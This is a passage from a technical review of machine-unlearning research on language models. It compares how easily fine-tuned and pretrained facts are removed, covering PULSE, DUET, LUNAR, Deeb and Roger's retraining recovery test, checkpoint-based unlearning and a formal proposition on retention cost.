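In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) measured the wider effects of unlearning in LLaVA-1.5-13B, using people from the MLLMU benchmark. They fine-tuned the model on facts about 100 fictional people, then removed its knowledge of 50 while trying to keep the rest. To test pretrained knowledge, they chose the 45 public figures the model already knew best and removed 20. They asked the model ten questions about each person's details, such as occupation and place of residence, five with a photograph and five in text alone. They measured general ability with MMBench, a standard test of skills such as recognising objects and reading charts.

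Gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and NPO lowered accuracy on the removed people in both settings. But removing the fictional people lowered the model's MMBench score by at most about 10%, while removing the celebrities lowered it by more than 90%. A model that has lost that much general ability will get most questions wrong, whoever they are about, so the drop in accuracy on the celebrities is not good evidence of selective forgetting.

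This is the largest gap in any of the comparisons, but the origin of the knowledge may not be the only difference between the two runs. Kawakami and colleagues say they used LoRA for the fictional people but do not mention it for the celebrities. If they updated all the weights in the celebrity run, that could account for some of the extra damage.

Their own results show how much such choices can matter. LLaVA has a language model and a smaller component, the projection, that converts image features into a form the language model can use. When gradient ascent updated both parts, the MMBench score fell from 75.1 to 71.1, a loss of about 5%. When it updated only the language model, the score fell to 48.8, a loss of 35%. The percentages in this test fit 50 people with five questions of each type, so it almost certainly used the fictional people, and the knowledge had the same origin in both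 cases.

In the same test, even the easier removal was not selective. When both parts were updated, accuracy on text questions fell from 76.8% to 35.2% for the removed people and from 76.8% to 29.2% for the people the model was supposed to remember. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that removing one invented person can do a lot of damage to the model's knowledge of others.

Kawakami and colleagues also removed 50 fictional people in five successive batches of ten, as a company might if requests arrived over several months. By the end, the model had lost almost all of its general ability, although removing all 50 at once had done little damage. Removing fine-tuned knowledge can therefore harm a model's other abilities.

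In the experiments with celebrities, Ma and colleagues' results suggest that tests on invented people overstate how much a method harms knowledge about similar people, while Kawakami and colleagues' results suggest that such tests understate how much it harms the model as a whole.

Both groups also chose celebrities whom the model knew well, because unlearning can only be tested on knowledge the model already has. Some of the difference between invented and real people in these experiments could therefore be due to the real people's fame.

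### The same facts, with and without fine-tuning

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, varied popularity and training stage separately. Their benchmark, DUET, has 28,600 questions built from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They started with 57,000 facts and kept those for which Llama-3.1-8B already gave answers close in meaning to the correct ones. They scored each fact's popularity by adding the Wikipedia link counts of the two things it connects. For example, the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland scores 2,435, and the fact that Thomas Bramwell Welch founded Welch's scores 44.

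They then compared the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, as released, with a version fine-tuned on all 28,600 facts using LoRA. The model already knew these facts before fine-tuning, unlike facts about an invented entity. (The same is true of LUME's task with real biographies.) Because the facts and questions are identical for both versions, differences in subject matter or wording cannot explain the results. But the comparison includes no facts that the model learned only in fine-tuning, so it cannot show how such facts would behave.

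The main experiments concern cities, the largest topic. Borisiuk and colleagues removed either the least popular or the most popular 5% of the city facts (482 questions each) and tested retention on 500 others. They scored the answers with ROUGE and had a DeepSeek language model judge whether each answer agreed with the correct one. The table gives the change in each score after two epochs of unlearning at the same learning rate (the size of each update). In each cell, the first number is for the pretrained version and the second is for the fine-tuned one.

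| Facts removed | Method | Forget set, ROUGE | Forget set, judged accuracy | Retained facts, judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Gradient ascent | −0.22 / −0.64 | −0.22 / −0.27 | −0.17 / −0.02 |
| Rare | Gradient difference | −0.23 / −0.23 | −0.23 / −0.20 | −0.09 / −0.01 |
| Rare | NPO | −0.24 / −0.56 | −0.23 / −0.25 | −0.09 / −0.03 |
| Popular | Gradient ascent | +0.15 / −0.73 | −0.11 / −0.60 | −0.09 / −0.31 |
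| Popular | Gradient difference | +0.14 / −0.72 | −0.10 / −0.61 | −0.08 / −0.27 |
| Popular | NPO | +0.16 / −0.57 | −0.12 / −0.59 | −0.02 / −0.18 |

For rare facts, ROUGE suggests that gradient ascent and NPO removed far more from the fine-tuned version, but judged accuracy shows almost no difference. This is probably because fine-tuning taught the model to word its answers exactly like the reference answers, and unlearning removed that wording along with some of the facts. The judge is not fully reliable either. Before unlearning, it scored the fine-tuned version's answers about rare facts at only 0.77, although ROUGE showed that they matched the correct answers almost word for word. By both measures, the pretrained version lost more of the facts it was supposed to keep.

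The results for popular facts were very different. The pretrained version's ROUGE score on them rose after unlearning, from 0.77 to about 0.92. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the updates acted as further training on familiar material. But the judged accuracy of the same answers fell from 0.92 to about 0.80, so the model was not relearning the facts. Before unlearning, it probably gave many correct answers that were worded differently from the reference, and the updates may have changed its wording.

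By either measure, the fine-tuned version lost much more of its knowledge of popular facts than the pretrained version. It also lost more of the facts it was meant to keep. The paper's overall claim that retention is 10–50% higher in fine-tuned models therefore fits the rare facts in this table but not the popular ones. It is hard to say which version fared better on popular facts, because the pretrained version kept more partly by forgetting less of what it was meant to forget. A fairer comparison would continue unlearning until both versions had forgotten the same amount, then measure how much each had lost of what it was meant to keep.

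The woman's details would be closer to DUET's rare facts than to its popular ones. For the rare facts, a fine-tuning pass made little difference to how much the model forgot, as measured by the judge, but it reduced the damage to other facts. However, DUET's rare facts are less obscure than hers, because they come from a public database and Llama could answer questions about them before any fine-tuning.

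Borisiuk and colleagues did not see the collapse that Kawakami and colleagues found. On MMLU and HellaSwag, two standard tests of language models, both versions stayed within 3% of their starting scores, whichever facts the researchers removed. The removals from the pretrained version were only partial, and thorough ones might have done more damage. But the result shows that updates aimed at pretrained knowledge don't always ruin a model.

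They also tried UNDIAL, a method that trains the model on an adjusted version of its own outputs. At the same learning rate, it lowered ROUGE on rare facts from 0.99 to 0.65 in the fine-tuned version and from 0.69 to 0.56 in the pretrained one. It had little effect on popular facts in either version.

Borisiuk and colleagues report that the pattern in Qwen-2.5-7B was much like Llama's, but that it partly reversed for popular facts in Gemma-7B. With gradient difference, Gemma's judged accuracy on these facts fell by 0.35 in the pretrained version and by only 0.02 in the fine-tuned one. NPO barely affected either version. Borisiuk and colleagues selected the facts by testing Llama, which may partly explain the difference. Before any unlearning, pretrained Gemma's judged accuracy was only 0.56 on the popular facts and 0.21 on the rare ones, so in many cases there may have been little to remove.

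### How much depends on LoRA

In the experiments above, Borisiuk and colleagues produced the fine-tuned version with LoRA. To check that this had not made unlearning artificially easy, they made another version by fine-tuning all the weights, then unlearned the city facts with LoRA as before. These are the ROUGE scores on the forget set, at the same learning rate:

| Method | Rare facts, LoRA fine-tuning | Rare facts, full fine-tuning | Popular facts, LoRA fine-tuning | Popular facts, full fine-tuning |
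|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.935 | 0.998 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.350 | 0.991 | 0.206 | 0.439 |
| Gradient difference | 0.756 | 0.993 | 0.220 | 0.821 |
| NPO | 0.428 | 0.987 | 0.364 | 0.997 |

Unlearning barely affected the rare facts when the model had learned them through full fine-tuning. The same updates had lowered the pretrained version's ROUGE score on those facts from 0.69 to between 0.45 and 0.48. At this learning rate, fully fine-tuned knowledge of rare facts was therefore harder to remove than pretrained knowledge, contrary to the idea that fine-tuned knowledge is fragile.

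Doubling the learning rate changed the result again. Gradient ascent then lowered the fully fine-tuned version's score on rare facts to 0.37, and NPO lowered it to 0.31. On a set of facts from mixed topics, even the original learning rate made the fully fine-tuned version collapse, with forget-set scores falling to between 0 and 0.14. Full fine-tuning therefore did not make the facts permanent, but it left only a narrow range of settings that had an effect without ruining the model.

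Borisiuk and colleagues take these results as a reason to prefer LoRA, because it makes unlearning more stable. The results are also a reason for caution about experiments that add knowledge with LoRA, as GEMMU did for all its invented concepts and Kawakami and colleagues did for their fictional people. In both experiments, the invented knowledge may have been easy to remove partly because it was added with LoRA. GEMMU acknowledges that full fine-tuning might behave differently. The comparison by Ma and colleagues is less exposed to this problem, since they followed TOFU's training procedure and apparently adjusted all the weights, but it concerns damage to the model's knowledge of other people, not the speed of forgetting.

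### A possible exception

All the methods so far gave mixed or poor results on pretrained knowledge, but Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, report near-perfect scores with a different approach. Their method, also called LUNAR, makes the model treat questions about the target like questions it cannot or will not answer. It starts by calculating a direction inside the model:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} a(x) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F} a(x)$$

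Here $a(x)$ stands for the activations that question $x$ produces at a chosen layer, $F$ is the forget set, and $D$ is a set of questions that the model normally declines, which can be harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist, such as imaginary countries. LUNAR then trains a single weight matrix in that layer until a forget-set question produces $a(x) + v$, while retain-set questions produce the same activations as before. This moves forget-set activations towards a refusal, rather than towards a random point as in RMU.

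Shen and colleagues tested it on two sets of fine-tuned knowledge, TOFU and PISTOL (a set of contracts between invented companies), and on pretrained knowledge of common facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. After unlearning, all three models' answers about the common facts shared no words with the correct answers. For the other facts, ROUGE-1 (word overlap regardless of order) was about 0.98 for Llama2-7B and Qwen2-7B, and 0.86 for Gemma-7B.

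They describe the unlearning of pretrained data as "equally effective", meaning that two choices of $D$ worked equally well. On common facts, redirecting the model towards harmful requests worked as well as redirecting it towards unanswerable questions, whereas on fine-tuned data, harmful requests worked better. The phrase does not mean that LUNAR works equally well on pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge.

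One can still make a rough comparison from their scores. For the fine-tuned data, they report a deviation score, which combines the two ROUGE results:

$$100\sqrt{\text{ROUGE}_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1 - \text{ROUGE}_{\text{retain}})^2}$$

A perfect score is 0. For Llama2-7B, LUNAR scored 7.8 on PISTOL and 14.9 on TOFU, and the same formula gives about 1.9 for the common facts. The ranking is the same for Qwen2-7B, with 5.9 on PISTOL, 14.3 on TOFU and about 2.3 for the common facts. For Gemma-7B, the common facts have the worst score, about 14.1, compared with 6.3 on PISTOL and 13.1 on TOFU. Taken at face value, these scores don't show that LUNAR is generally worse at unlearning pretrained knowledge.

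But the two tasks are quite different. Shen and colleagues removed the common facts individually, while the TOFU task removes everything the model learned about an author. Making a model decline one question about *Romeo and Juliet* is much easier than removing everything it knows about Shakespeare. Answer length also affects the scores. Common facts have short answers, and a refusal is unlikely to contain the right one by chance. TOFU answers are full sentences that repeat parts of the question. LUNAR's refusals also repeat parts of the question, which Shen and colleagues point out makes its TOFU scores look worse. They report common-fact results only for LUNAR, so we can't tell whether gradient ascent or NPO would have struggled on the same task.

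A model also gets a better deviation score for refusing to answer than for not knowing the answer. On PISTOL, LUNAR scored 7.8, while a Llama model that had never seen the contracts to be removed scored 34.1, which is much worse, even though unlearning is supposed to imitate such a model. The Llama model guessed at the answers, and some of its guesses shared words with the true ones. The results are good evidence that a small change to the weights can stop a model from stating a well-known fact while leaving its other answers mostly intact, but weaker evidence that the fact is no longer in the model.

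### The designs side by side

The measures in these papers are too different to combine into a single estimate of how much easier fine-tuned knowledge is to remove.

| Paper | Design | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 20 TOFU authors against 20 celebrities, one removal at a time, five methods | Llama2-7B-Base | Combined score on knowledge to be kept | Three methods damaged other invented authors more than the rest; no such gap for celebrities |
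| *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* | Real against invented people and landmarks; LoRA throughout | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Share of the forget-set score left after each epoch | Faster forgetting of invented concepts, especially under NPO; smaller gap on average over eight methods |
| Kawakami and colleagues | 50 fictional people against 20 celebrities, three methods; LoRA stated only for the fictional people | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Accuracy on removed and kept people; MMBench | MMBench loss of at most about 10% for fictional people and over 90% for celebrities |
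| Borisiuk and colleagues | The same real facts with and without a fine-tuning pass, split by popularity | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B | ROUGE and judged accuracy | On Llama with LoRA fine-tuning: similar judged forgetting of rare facts at lower cost, and much more forgetting of popular facts at higher cost; different results after full fine-tuning |
| Shen and colleagues | Invented contracts and authors, and separately single common facts | Llama2-7B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2-7B | ROUGE-1 on forget and retain sets | No overlap with the correct answers for common facts, with 0.86 to 0.99 on the retain set; tasks not matched |

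## Whether removed facts return after retraining on related facts

All the comparisons above score a model's outputs after unlearning. If its answers are wrong, the model may have lost the facts, or it may still hold them but be less likely to state them. The difference would matter to the woman who wants her details removed, because someone might later extract facts the model still holds. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for this difference with both pretrained and fine-tuned facts. In the corrected version of the paper, from February 2025, the pretrained facts nearly always came back after retraining, but invented facts added by fine-tuning did not come back with two of the three unlearning methods.

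### Removing a fact and hiding it

Earlier work suggested that unlearning often hides knowledge instead of removing it. Deeb and Roger cite a method meant to make a model forget Harry Potter. Other researchers recovered the information in several ways, including by changing the format of the questions. The unlearning method RMU withstood many automated attacks, but people could get around it with prompts they wrote by hand.

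Deeb and Roger define removal using the example of the World Health Organization, which dates from 1948. In a hypothetical world where the true year was 1949, the training data would contain that year instead, and developers would train the model and unlearn the fact in the same way. If unlearning fully removes the fact, nobody could tell from the final weights which year was true. The weights might still differ a little because training involves chance, but the difference would not depend on the year.

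In symbols, let $Y$ be the correct answer, $w$ the weights after training and $U(w)$ the weights after unlearning. The requirement is

$$I(U(w); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, it ranges from 0 bits, when the weights give no clue to the year, to 1 bit, when they settle the question. Method B in the truth-ratio example above would fail this requirement, because the true answer's unusually low probability gives it away.

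The definition works only for facts that are practically impossible to guess. A model that had never seen the founding date could still use its general knowledge of history to rule out the Middle Ages, but it could not tell whether the date was in 1948 or 1949.

### Retraining on some of the facts

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by attacking the model. They apply unlearning to a set of largely unrelated facts. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on most of these facts, called $T$, and test it on the rest, called $V$.

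The test assumes that unlearning hid many facts in the same way. Suppose a model still holds many historical dates but has learned to answer questions about them wrongly. Retraining it on the correct dates of some events should restore correct answers about both those events and the ones left out of retraining, whose dates are in $V$. If the dates are gone from the weights, the model can only guess at those in $V$.

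Other researchers had measured how many training steps a model needs to relearn what it lost. This measure has no reliable baseline, so it is hard to tell from the number of steps whether the information was hidden in the model or learned afresh. Retraining on the tested facts also teaches them again, so Deeb and Roger retrain on $T$ and test only on $V$. This works as long as $T$ contains no clues to $V$.

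A good unlearning method should withstand the best attack anyone can find. The ideal method $U^*$ is therefore

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \max_A \mathbb{E}\left[\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of } A_T(U(w))\right]$$

Here $A_T$ is an attack that can use the facts in $T$, and the average is over different ways of dividing the facts. Retraining is only one possible attack, so a stronger one might recover more.

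They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

Suppose an unlearned model answers 30% of the held-out questions correctly at first and 72% after retraining. The original model answers 80% correctly after the same retraining. The recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format could raise its score too.

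The questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. In this example, the recovery rate would therefore be about 31% (25/80) even if the facts had been completely removed. Counting only accuracy above chance, the unlearned model recovered about 85% of the original model's accuracy, (72 − 25)/(80 − 25). The published recovery rates are not adjusted for chance, so they are somewhat higher than they would otherwise be.

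### The facts and the methods

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, with three sets of facts from pretraining and one set of invented birthdays:

| Dataset | Example of a fact | Where the model learned it | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | A dynamometer wattmeter's moving-coil circuit should have high resistance | Pretraining | Other MMLU subjects |
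| WMDP-Deduped | Linux's "seccomp" mode restricts the system calls a process can make | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | Fine-tuning | Some MMLU subjects |

Each set has five parts of 157 facts. The attacker retrains the model on four parts (628 facts) and tests it on the fifth. To avoid retraining on facts that hint at the held-out ones, Deeb and Roger grouped MMLU's subjects into ten broad categories and used four for retraining, one for testing and five as the retain set. From WMDP's 3,260 questions on biology and computer security, they removed those that test a skill and those that resemble another question, leaving 785. For the birthdays, they generated the names and years at random.

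The unlearning used plain statements, such as "In 1965, Aidan Li was born", while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. Unlearning is supposed to remove a fact in whatever form it appears, so a method that disrupts only one form should not pass.

They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method they call random incorrect answer, which trains the model on false statements. To unlearn the date of Juan Carlos's accession, for example, it would train the model on sentences that give the year as 1971, 1973 and 1978. To limit damage to the models, they set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5% of its original level.

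They retrained at six learning rates, with six passes through the facts at each, and reported the best accuracy. They did this for two choices of the held-out part and averaged the two results.

### Which facts came back

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three sets of pretrained facts. Gradient difference and RMU clearly lowered accuracy before the retraining, so their high recovery rates mean they mostly hid the facts rather than removing them. Training on false statements lowered accuracy less, so part of its high recovery rate comes from facts it never suppressed.

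WMDP had released its own RMU-treated version of another model, Zephyr-7B. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy when they retrained it, so poor settings probably don't explain the result for RMU. They also attacked a model treated with RepNoise, a method meant to make later fine-tuning on harmful material fail. Finding settings that worked took longer, but they eventually matched the accuracy they got from fine-tuning the original model.

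For the birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% with gradient difference and with training on false statements, but it was still high with RMU. Since the original model cannot score above 100%, accuracy on the held-out birthdays must also have been below 35% with the first two methods, not far above guessing.

A tester who used only these birthdays would conclude that gradient difference removes most facts from the weights, although it mostly hid the pretrained ones. The tester would also rank it far above RMU, even though neither did well on pretrained facts. If a company chose a method this way and released the weights, someone who knew a few of the unlearned facts might retrain the model on those and recover others.

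RMU's high recovery rate also shows that fine-tuned facts don't always disappear when a model stops stating them. Recovery may differ between the methods because RMU pushes the activations for all the forget texts towards the same meaningless point, so retraining on some of the facts could undo the push for all of them. Gradient difference and training on false statements instead change the probabilities of particular answers. But those two methods also left the pretrained facts largely recoverable, so the choice of method can't be the whole explanation.

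### Whether the test could have missed the birthdays

Deeb and Roger checked whether the retraining attack recovers birthdays that are still in the model, since otherwise low accuracy after retraining would not be good evidence of removal. They also checked whether retraining on some birthdays helps a model guess others, because high accuracy would then not be good evidence that the birthdays had only been hidden.

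A control experiment tested whether some birthdays give clues to others by retraining a copy of the model that had never learned any of them. The copy's best accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. But with two tests of 157 questions each, the margin of error is up to about 5.5 percentage points either way, and reporting the best of many attempts also pushes the figure up. The control therefore gives little sign that the birthdays help predict one another. It is also a better benchmark than 25% for the unlearned models, because their results were also the best of many attempts. By that benchmark, a model with just under 35% accuracy is hard to distinguish from one that never learned the birthdays.

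The other check used birthdays that were certain to remain in the weights after unlearning. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers frozen, so all the learning took place in the first half. They then froze the first half and ran gradient difference on the second, which could stop the later layers from using the birthdays but could not erase them from the earlier layers. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The unlearning worked only after an extensive search for settings and several attempts, while the retraining needed no repeated attempts.

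Retraining can therefore recover hidden birthdays, even when unlearning has brought accuracy close to chance. However, the frozen layers forced the model to hide the birthdays in an artificial way, and Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result applies to more natural cases. They also point out that retraining might fail if unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the model, because undoing the change for one fact would not restore the others. The low recovery rates for the birthdays are therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that unlearning removed them.

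### A few duplicate names

Deeb and Roger's first published results for the birthdays were the opposite of the current ones. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays. With that version, retraining recovered the fine-tuned birthdays after unlearning, just as it recovered the pretrained facts.

A reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, then asked about duplicate names. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates with unique pairs of names and birthdays and reran the experiments. This time, retraining could not recover most of the information after gradient difference or training on false statements. The conclusion from the frozen-layer test stayed the same, although recovery went from 32% to 92% in an earlier version of the paper and from 35% to 83% in the later one.

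The correction improves the dataset, since a question about someone with two birthdays has no single right answer. But it is odd that a few duplicates made so much difference, and Deeb and Roger do not explain why in their note on the correction. If such a small change can reverse the result, other details of how testers write invented facts and train models on them might matter just as much.

Deeb and Roger conclude only that tests on fine-tuned information "may overestimate robustness" compared with tests on pretrained information. Their evidence comes from one dataset of fine-tuned facts, although the result was consistent over several rounds of fine-tuning and unlearning. The finding about pretrained facts is better supported, because it held for three datasets and the correction did not affect it.

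### Random facts or fine-tuned facts

The birthdays may have been easy to remove because they were random, rather than because the model learned them in fine-tuning. Nothing about the name Aidan Li suggests 1965, so the model has to memorise each person's birthday separately. A fact stored in isolation might be easier to erase, and retraining on some birthdays might not restore others because they have nothing in common. If so, random facts learned in pretraining would behave the same way.

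Retraining restored random birthdays after RMU and again in the frozen-layer test. These results fit poorly with the idea that retraining can't restore isolated facts. If isolation matters, it is more likely because isolated facts are easier to erase.

The historical dates are also some evidence that isolation isn't the main reason the birthdays disappeared. Each exact date should be fairly isolated too, since the year Pac-Man came out has little to do with the year Juan Carlos became king. If isolation were the main reason, we would expect the recovery rate to be lowest for the birthdays, higher for the historical dates, higher again for WMDP and highest for the general knowledge in MMLU. Instead, the three pretrained sets had similarly high rates, and only the birthdays were far below.

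But a historical date is easier to infer from other facts than a random birthday. Juan Carlos came to the throne in 1975 because Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator, died that year. A model that had lost the accession date could work it out if it still knew when Franco died. Deeb and Roger could check whether the birthdays contained clues by retraining a model that had never learned them, but they had no such model for the pretrained facts. Some of the recovery of pretrained facts may therefore be inference, though inference seems unlikely to account for a rate of at least 88% on all three datasets.

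Scattering the same random birthdays through a pretraining corpus would directly test whether learning them in pretraining makes them harder to remove. The experiment seems possible in principle, because models can memorise arbitrary strings such as phone numbers during pretraining, even when the strings appear only a few times.

Separate research also suggests that what a model learns in fine-tuning may be easily undone. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* reports that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (Poppi and Lukas, 2026) describes how later training on harmless data can partly undo behaviours a model learned earlier. If the same applied to facts, almost any further training might make a model lose the birthdays, whether or not anyone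 was trying to remove them.

Facts may be more durable than behaviours, however. Researchers have found that training a model to talk like a pirate can remove unrelated habits from earlier fine-tuning, especially habits added with LoRA. But when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the MMLU test questions and then gave it the same pirate training, its accuracy on those questions fell very little. A higher learning rate made it forget more, but it still kept most of what it had learned. Unrelated training may therefore not erase the birthdays, even if gradient difference can.

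## Why a fine-tuning update may be easy to undo

The simplest explanation for the birthday result is that a model without the birthdays existed just before fine-tuning. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of a pretrained model and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ its weights after fine-tuning on some invented people. The fine-tuning update is the difference, $\Delta_{\text{ft}} = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0$. Anyone who kept both sets of weights can subtract $\Delta_{\text{ft}}$ from $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ to recover $\theta_0$, which was never trained on Aidan Li's birthday.

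Unlearning methods are not given $\Delta_{\text{ft}}$, but gradient ascent may still roughly reverse it if it uses the examples that taught the model a fact, because it moves the weights in the opposite direction to ordinary training. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* gives this as one reason why tests on fine-tuned knowledge may make such methods look more effective than they are.

Restoring earlier weights is a worse option for the woman who wants her details removed. The model trained on her page somewhere among trillions of tokens, and then on a great deal of other text. Going back to the weights from just before her page would also remove everything the model learned afterwards.

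### Earlier checkpoints

Developers do usually have some earlier weights, because they save checkpoints during training in case a run fails. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use these for unlearning. They take a checkpoint $\theta_C$ from before the model saw the forget set, fine-tune it on the forget set to get $\theta_{C+F}$, and subtract the resulting change from the final model:

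$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{final}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{C+F} - \theta_C)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much to subtract. If a retain set is available, Rezaei and colleagues add back a similar difference computed from it. Earlier researchers computed the difference from the final model instead, which worked less well. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that because the final model has already learned the forget set, the difference gets mixed up with other things the model knows. Checkpoints close to the forget set worked best, but some from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier were still useful.

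So a company with checkpoints can use more than the finished model. However, the experiments removed material from fine-tuning (TOFU) or from a later stage of continued pretraining, so the model from just before that training was an obvious checkpoint to use. The woman's details may be on several pages that the model was trained on at different times, and the company would need to know when training reached the first one. Rezaei and colleagues hope that developers will start to keep such records. The method also needs a forget set, which the company would still have to write.

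### A proof about the cost of forgetting

The GEMMU team turned the contrast between fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge into a mathematical result, Proposition 1. It concerns two scores for a model with weights $\theta$:

- $s_{\text{target}}(\theta)$ measures knowledge of the concept to be removed.
- $s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta)$ measures knowledge of concepts the model should keep.

Both scores could be, for example, the average log-probability of the correct answers. Forgetting succeeds when the target score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. The drop in retention is $s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_0) - s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_u)$, where $\theta_u$ are the weights after unlearning.

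The original model had not learned the fine-tuned concept, so $s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) \le \tau$. Subtracting the fine-tuning update gives $\theta_u = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \Delta_{\text{ft}} = \theta_0$, which therefore meets the forgetting threshold. The drop in held-out score relative to the original model is $s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_0) - s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_0) = 0$.

For pretrained knowledge, $\theta_0$ already contains the concept, and its target score must fall by at least $\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - \tau > 0$. The unlearned weights are $\theta_0 + \delta$. The proof makes three assumptions about a region $\Theta$ of possible weights around $\theta_0$.

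**A1.** The target score cannot change too fast. For some constant $K > 0$ and any two points in the region,

$$|s_{\text{target}}(\theta) - s_{\text{target}}(\theta')| \le K\,\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$$

**A2.** The original model is close to its best on the held-out concepts, so a small change to the weights can improve their score only slowly. For some $\varepsilon_0 \ge 0$,

$$\lVert\nabla s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_0)\rVert \le \varepsilon_0$$

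**A3.** Every change to the weights also carries a penalty that grows with the square of its size. For some $\mu > 0$ and any $\theta_0 + \delta$ in the region,

$$\text{retention cost} \ge \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - \langle\nabla s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_0), \delta\rangle$$

The proof also requires $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/(2K)$. This ensures that the change needed for forgetting is large enough for the penalty in A3 to outweigh any improvement that A2 allows.

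The first step is to find how far the weights must move. The target score has to fall by at least $\gamma$, and by A1 it can fall by at most $K\lVert\delta\rVert$, so

$$\lVert\delta\rVert \ge \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

The next step is to find what a move of that size costs. A3 gives a lower bound on the retention cost. By A2, the gradient term can reduce this bound by at most $\varepsilon_0\lVert\delta\rVert$, which leaves

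$$\text{retention cost} \ge \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - \varepsilon_0\lVert\delta\rVert = \lVert\delta\rVert\left(\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert - \varepsilon_0\right)$$

The last step combines the two results. Since $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is at least $\gamma/K$, the bracket is at least $\mu\gamma/(2K) - \varepsilon_0$, which is positive by the extra condition. Replacing $\lVert\delta\rVert$ with $\gamma/K$ in both places can only make the product smaller, so the retention cost has a positive lower bound:

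$$\text{retention cost} \ge \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

For a made-up example, let $K = 1$, $\mu = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$. The extra condition holds because 0.1 is less than 0.25. The weights must move by at least 0.5. The penalty for that move is $0.5^2/2 = 0.125$, and the largest possible improvement is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, so the held-out score drops by at least 0.075. If the scores are average log-probabilities, the target answers are about 39% less likely and the held-out answers at least 7% less likely.

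The minimum cost rises disproportionately as forgetting becomes more thorough. With $\gamma = 1$ and the other numbers unchanged, it increases from 0.075 to 0.4. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.3$, the extra condition fails, so the proposition no longer guarantees any cost.

### How much the proof establishes

The result for fine-tuned knowledge shows that a solution without trade-offs exists, but not that an unlearning method will find it. Nothing in gradient ascent's objective stops it at $\theta_0$, since the loss keeps falling as the correct answers become less likely. In Ma and colleagues' tests on TOFU authors, all five methods pushed ROUGE below the earlier model's level, so none simply restored that model.

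The solution also has zero retention cost only because the proposition compares the result with $\theta_0$, and subtracting the whole update restores $\theta_0$. A tester starts from $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, and in TOFU the authors to be kept are invented too, so subtracting the whole update would erase all 200 authors, including the 180 or more that the model is supposed to remember. To remove only some authors, a method has to undo their part of the update and leave the rest, but one training run on all the authors produces a single combined update.

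Similarly, repeating pretraining without the woman's pages would remove her details with almost no loss of other knowledge, although it would take a great deal of computation. This is consistent with the proposition, which covers only adjustments to the existing weights within a region around $\theta_0$ where its assumptions hold.

The argument depends mostly on A3, which the GEMMU team calls a strong assumption. A3 is meant to express the idea that pretrained knowledge is entangled with other useful knowledge, but it goes further and assumes that every possible change to the weights lowers the held-out score. That can't be strictly true of many language models. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token it can read. If the model uses separate embeddings for reading and writing, changing the reading embedding of a token that appears in none of the held-out questions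 or answers leaves the held-out score unchanged.

A weaker assumption, with a penalty only for changes that reduce the target score, would avoid this problem and give the same bound. But the proof would still assume that forgetting the target harms other knowledge, which is the point in dispute. It shows how that harm would grow if pretrained knowledge is entangled in this way. Experiments are needed to show whether it is entangled, and how badly.

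### Whether fine-tuning changes only the surface

Deeb and Roger offer a different explanation for their birthday result. They suspect that the changes fine-tuning makes are "relatively superficial and easy to reverse", and cite *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), by Jain, Kirk and colleagues.

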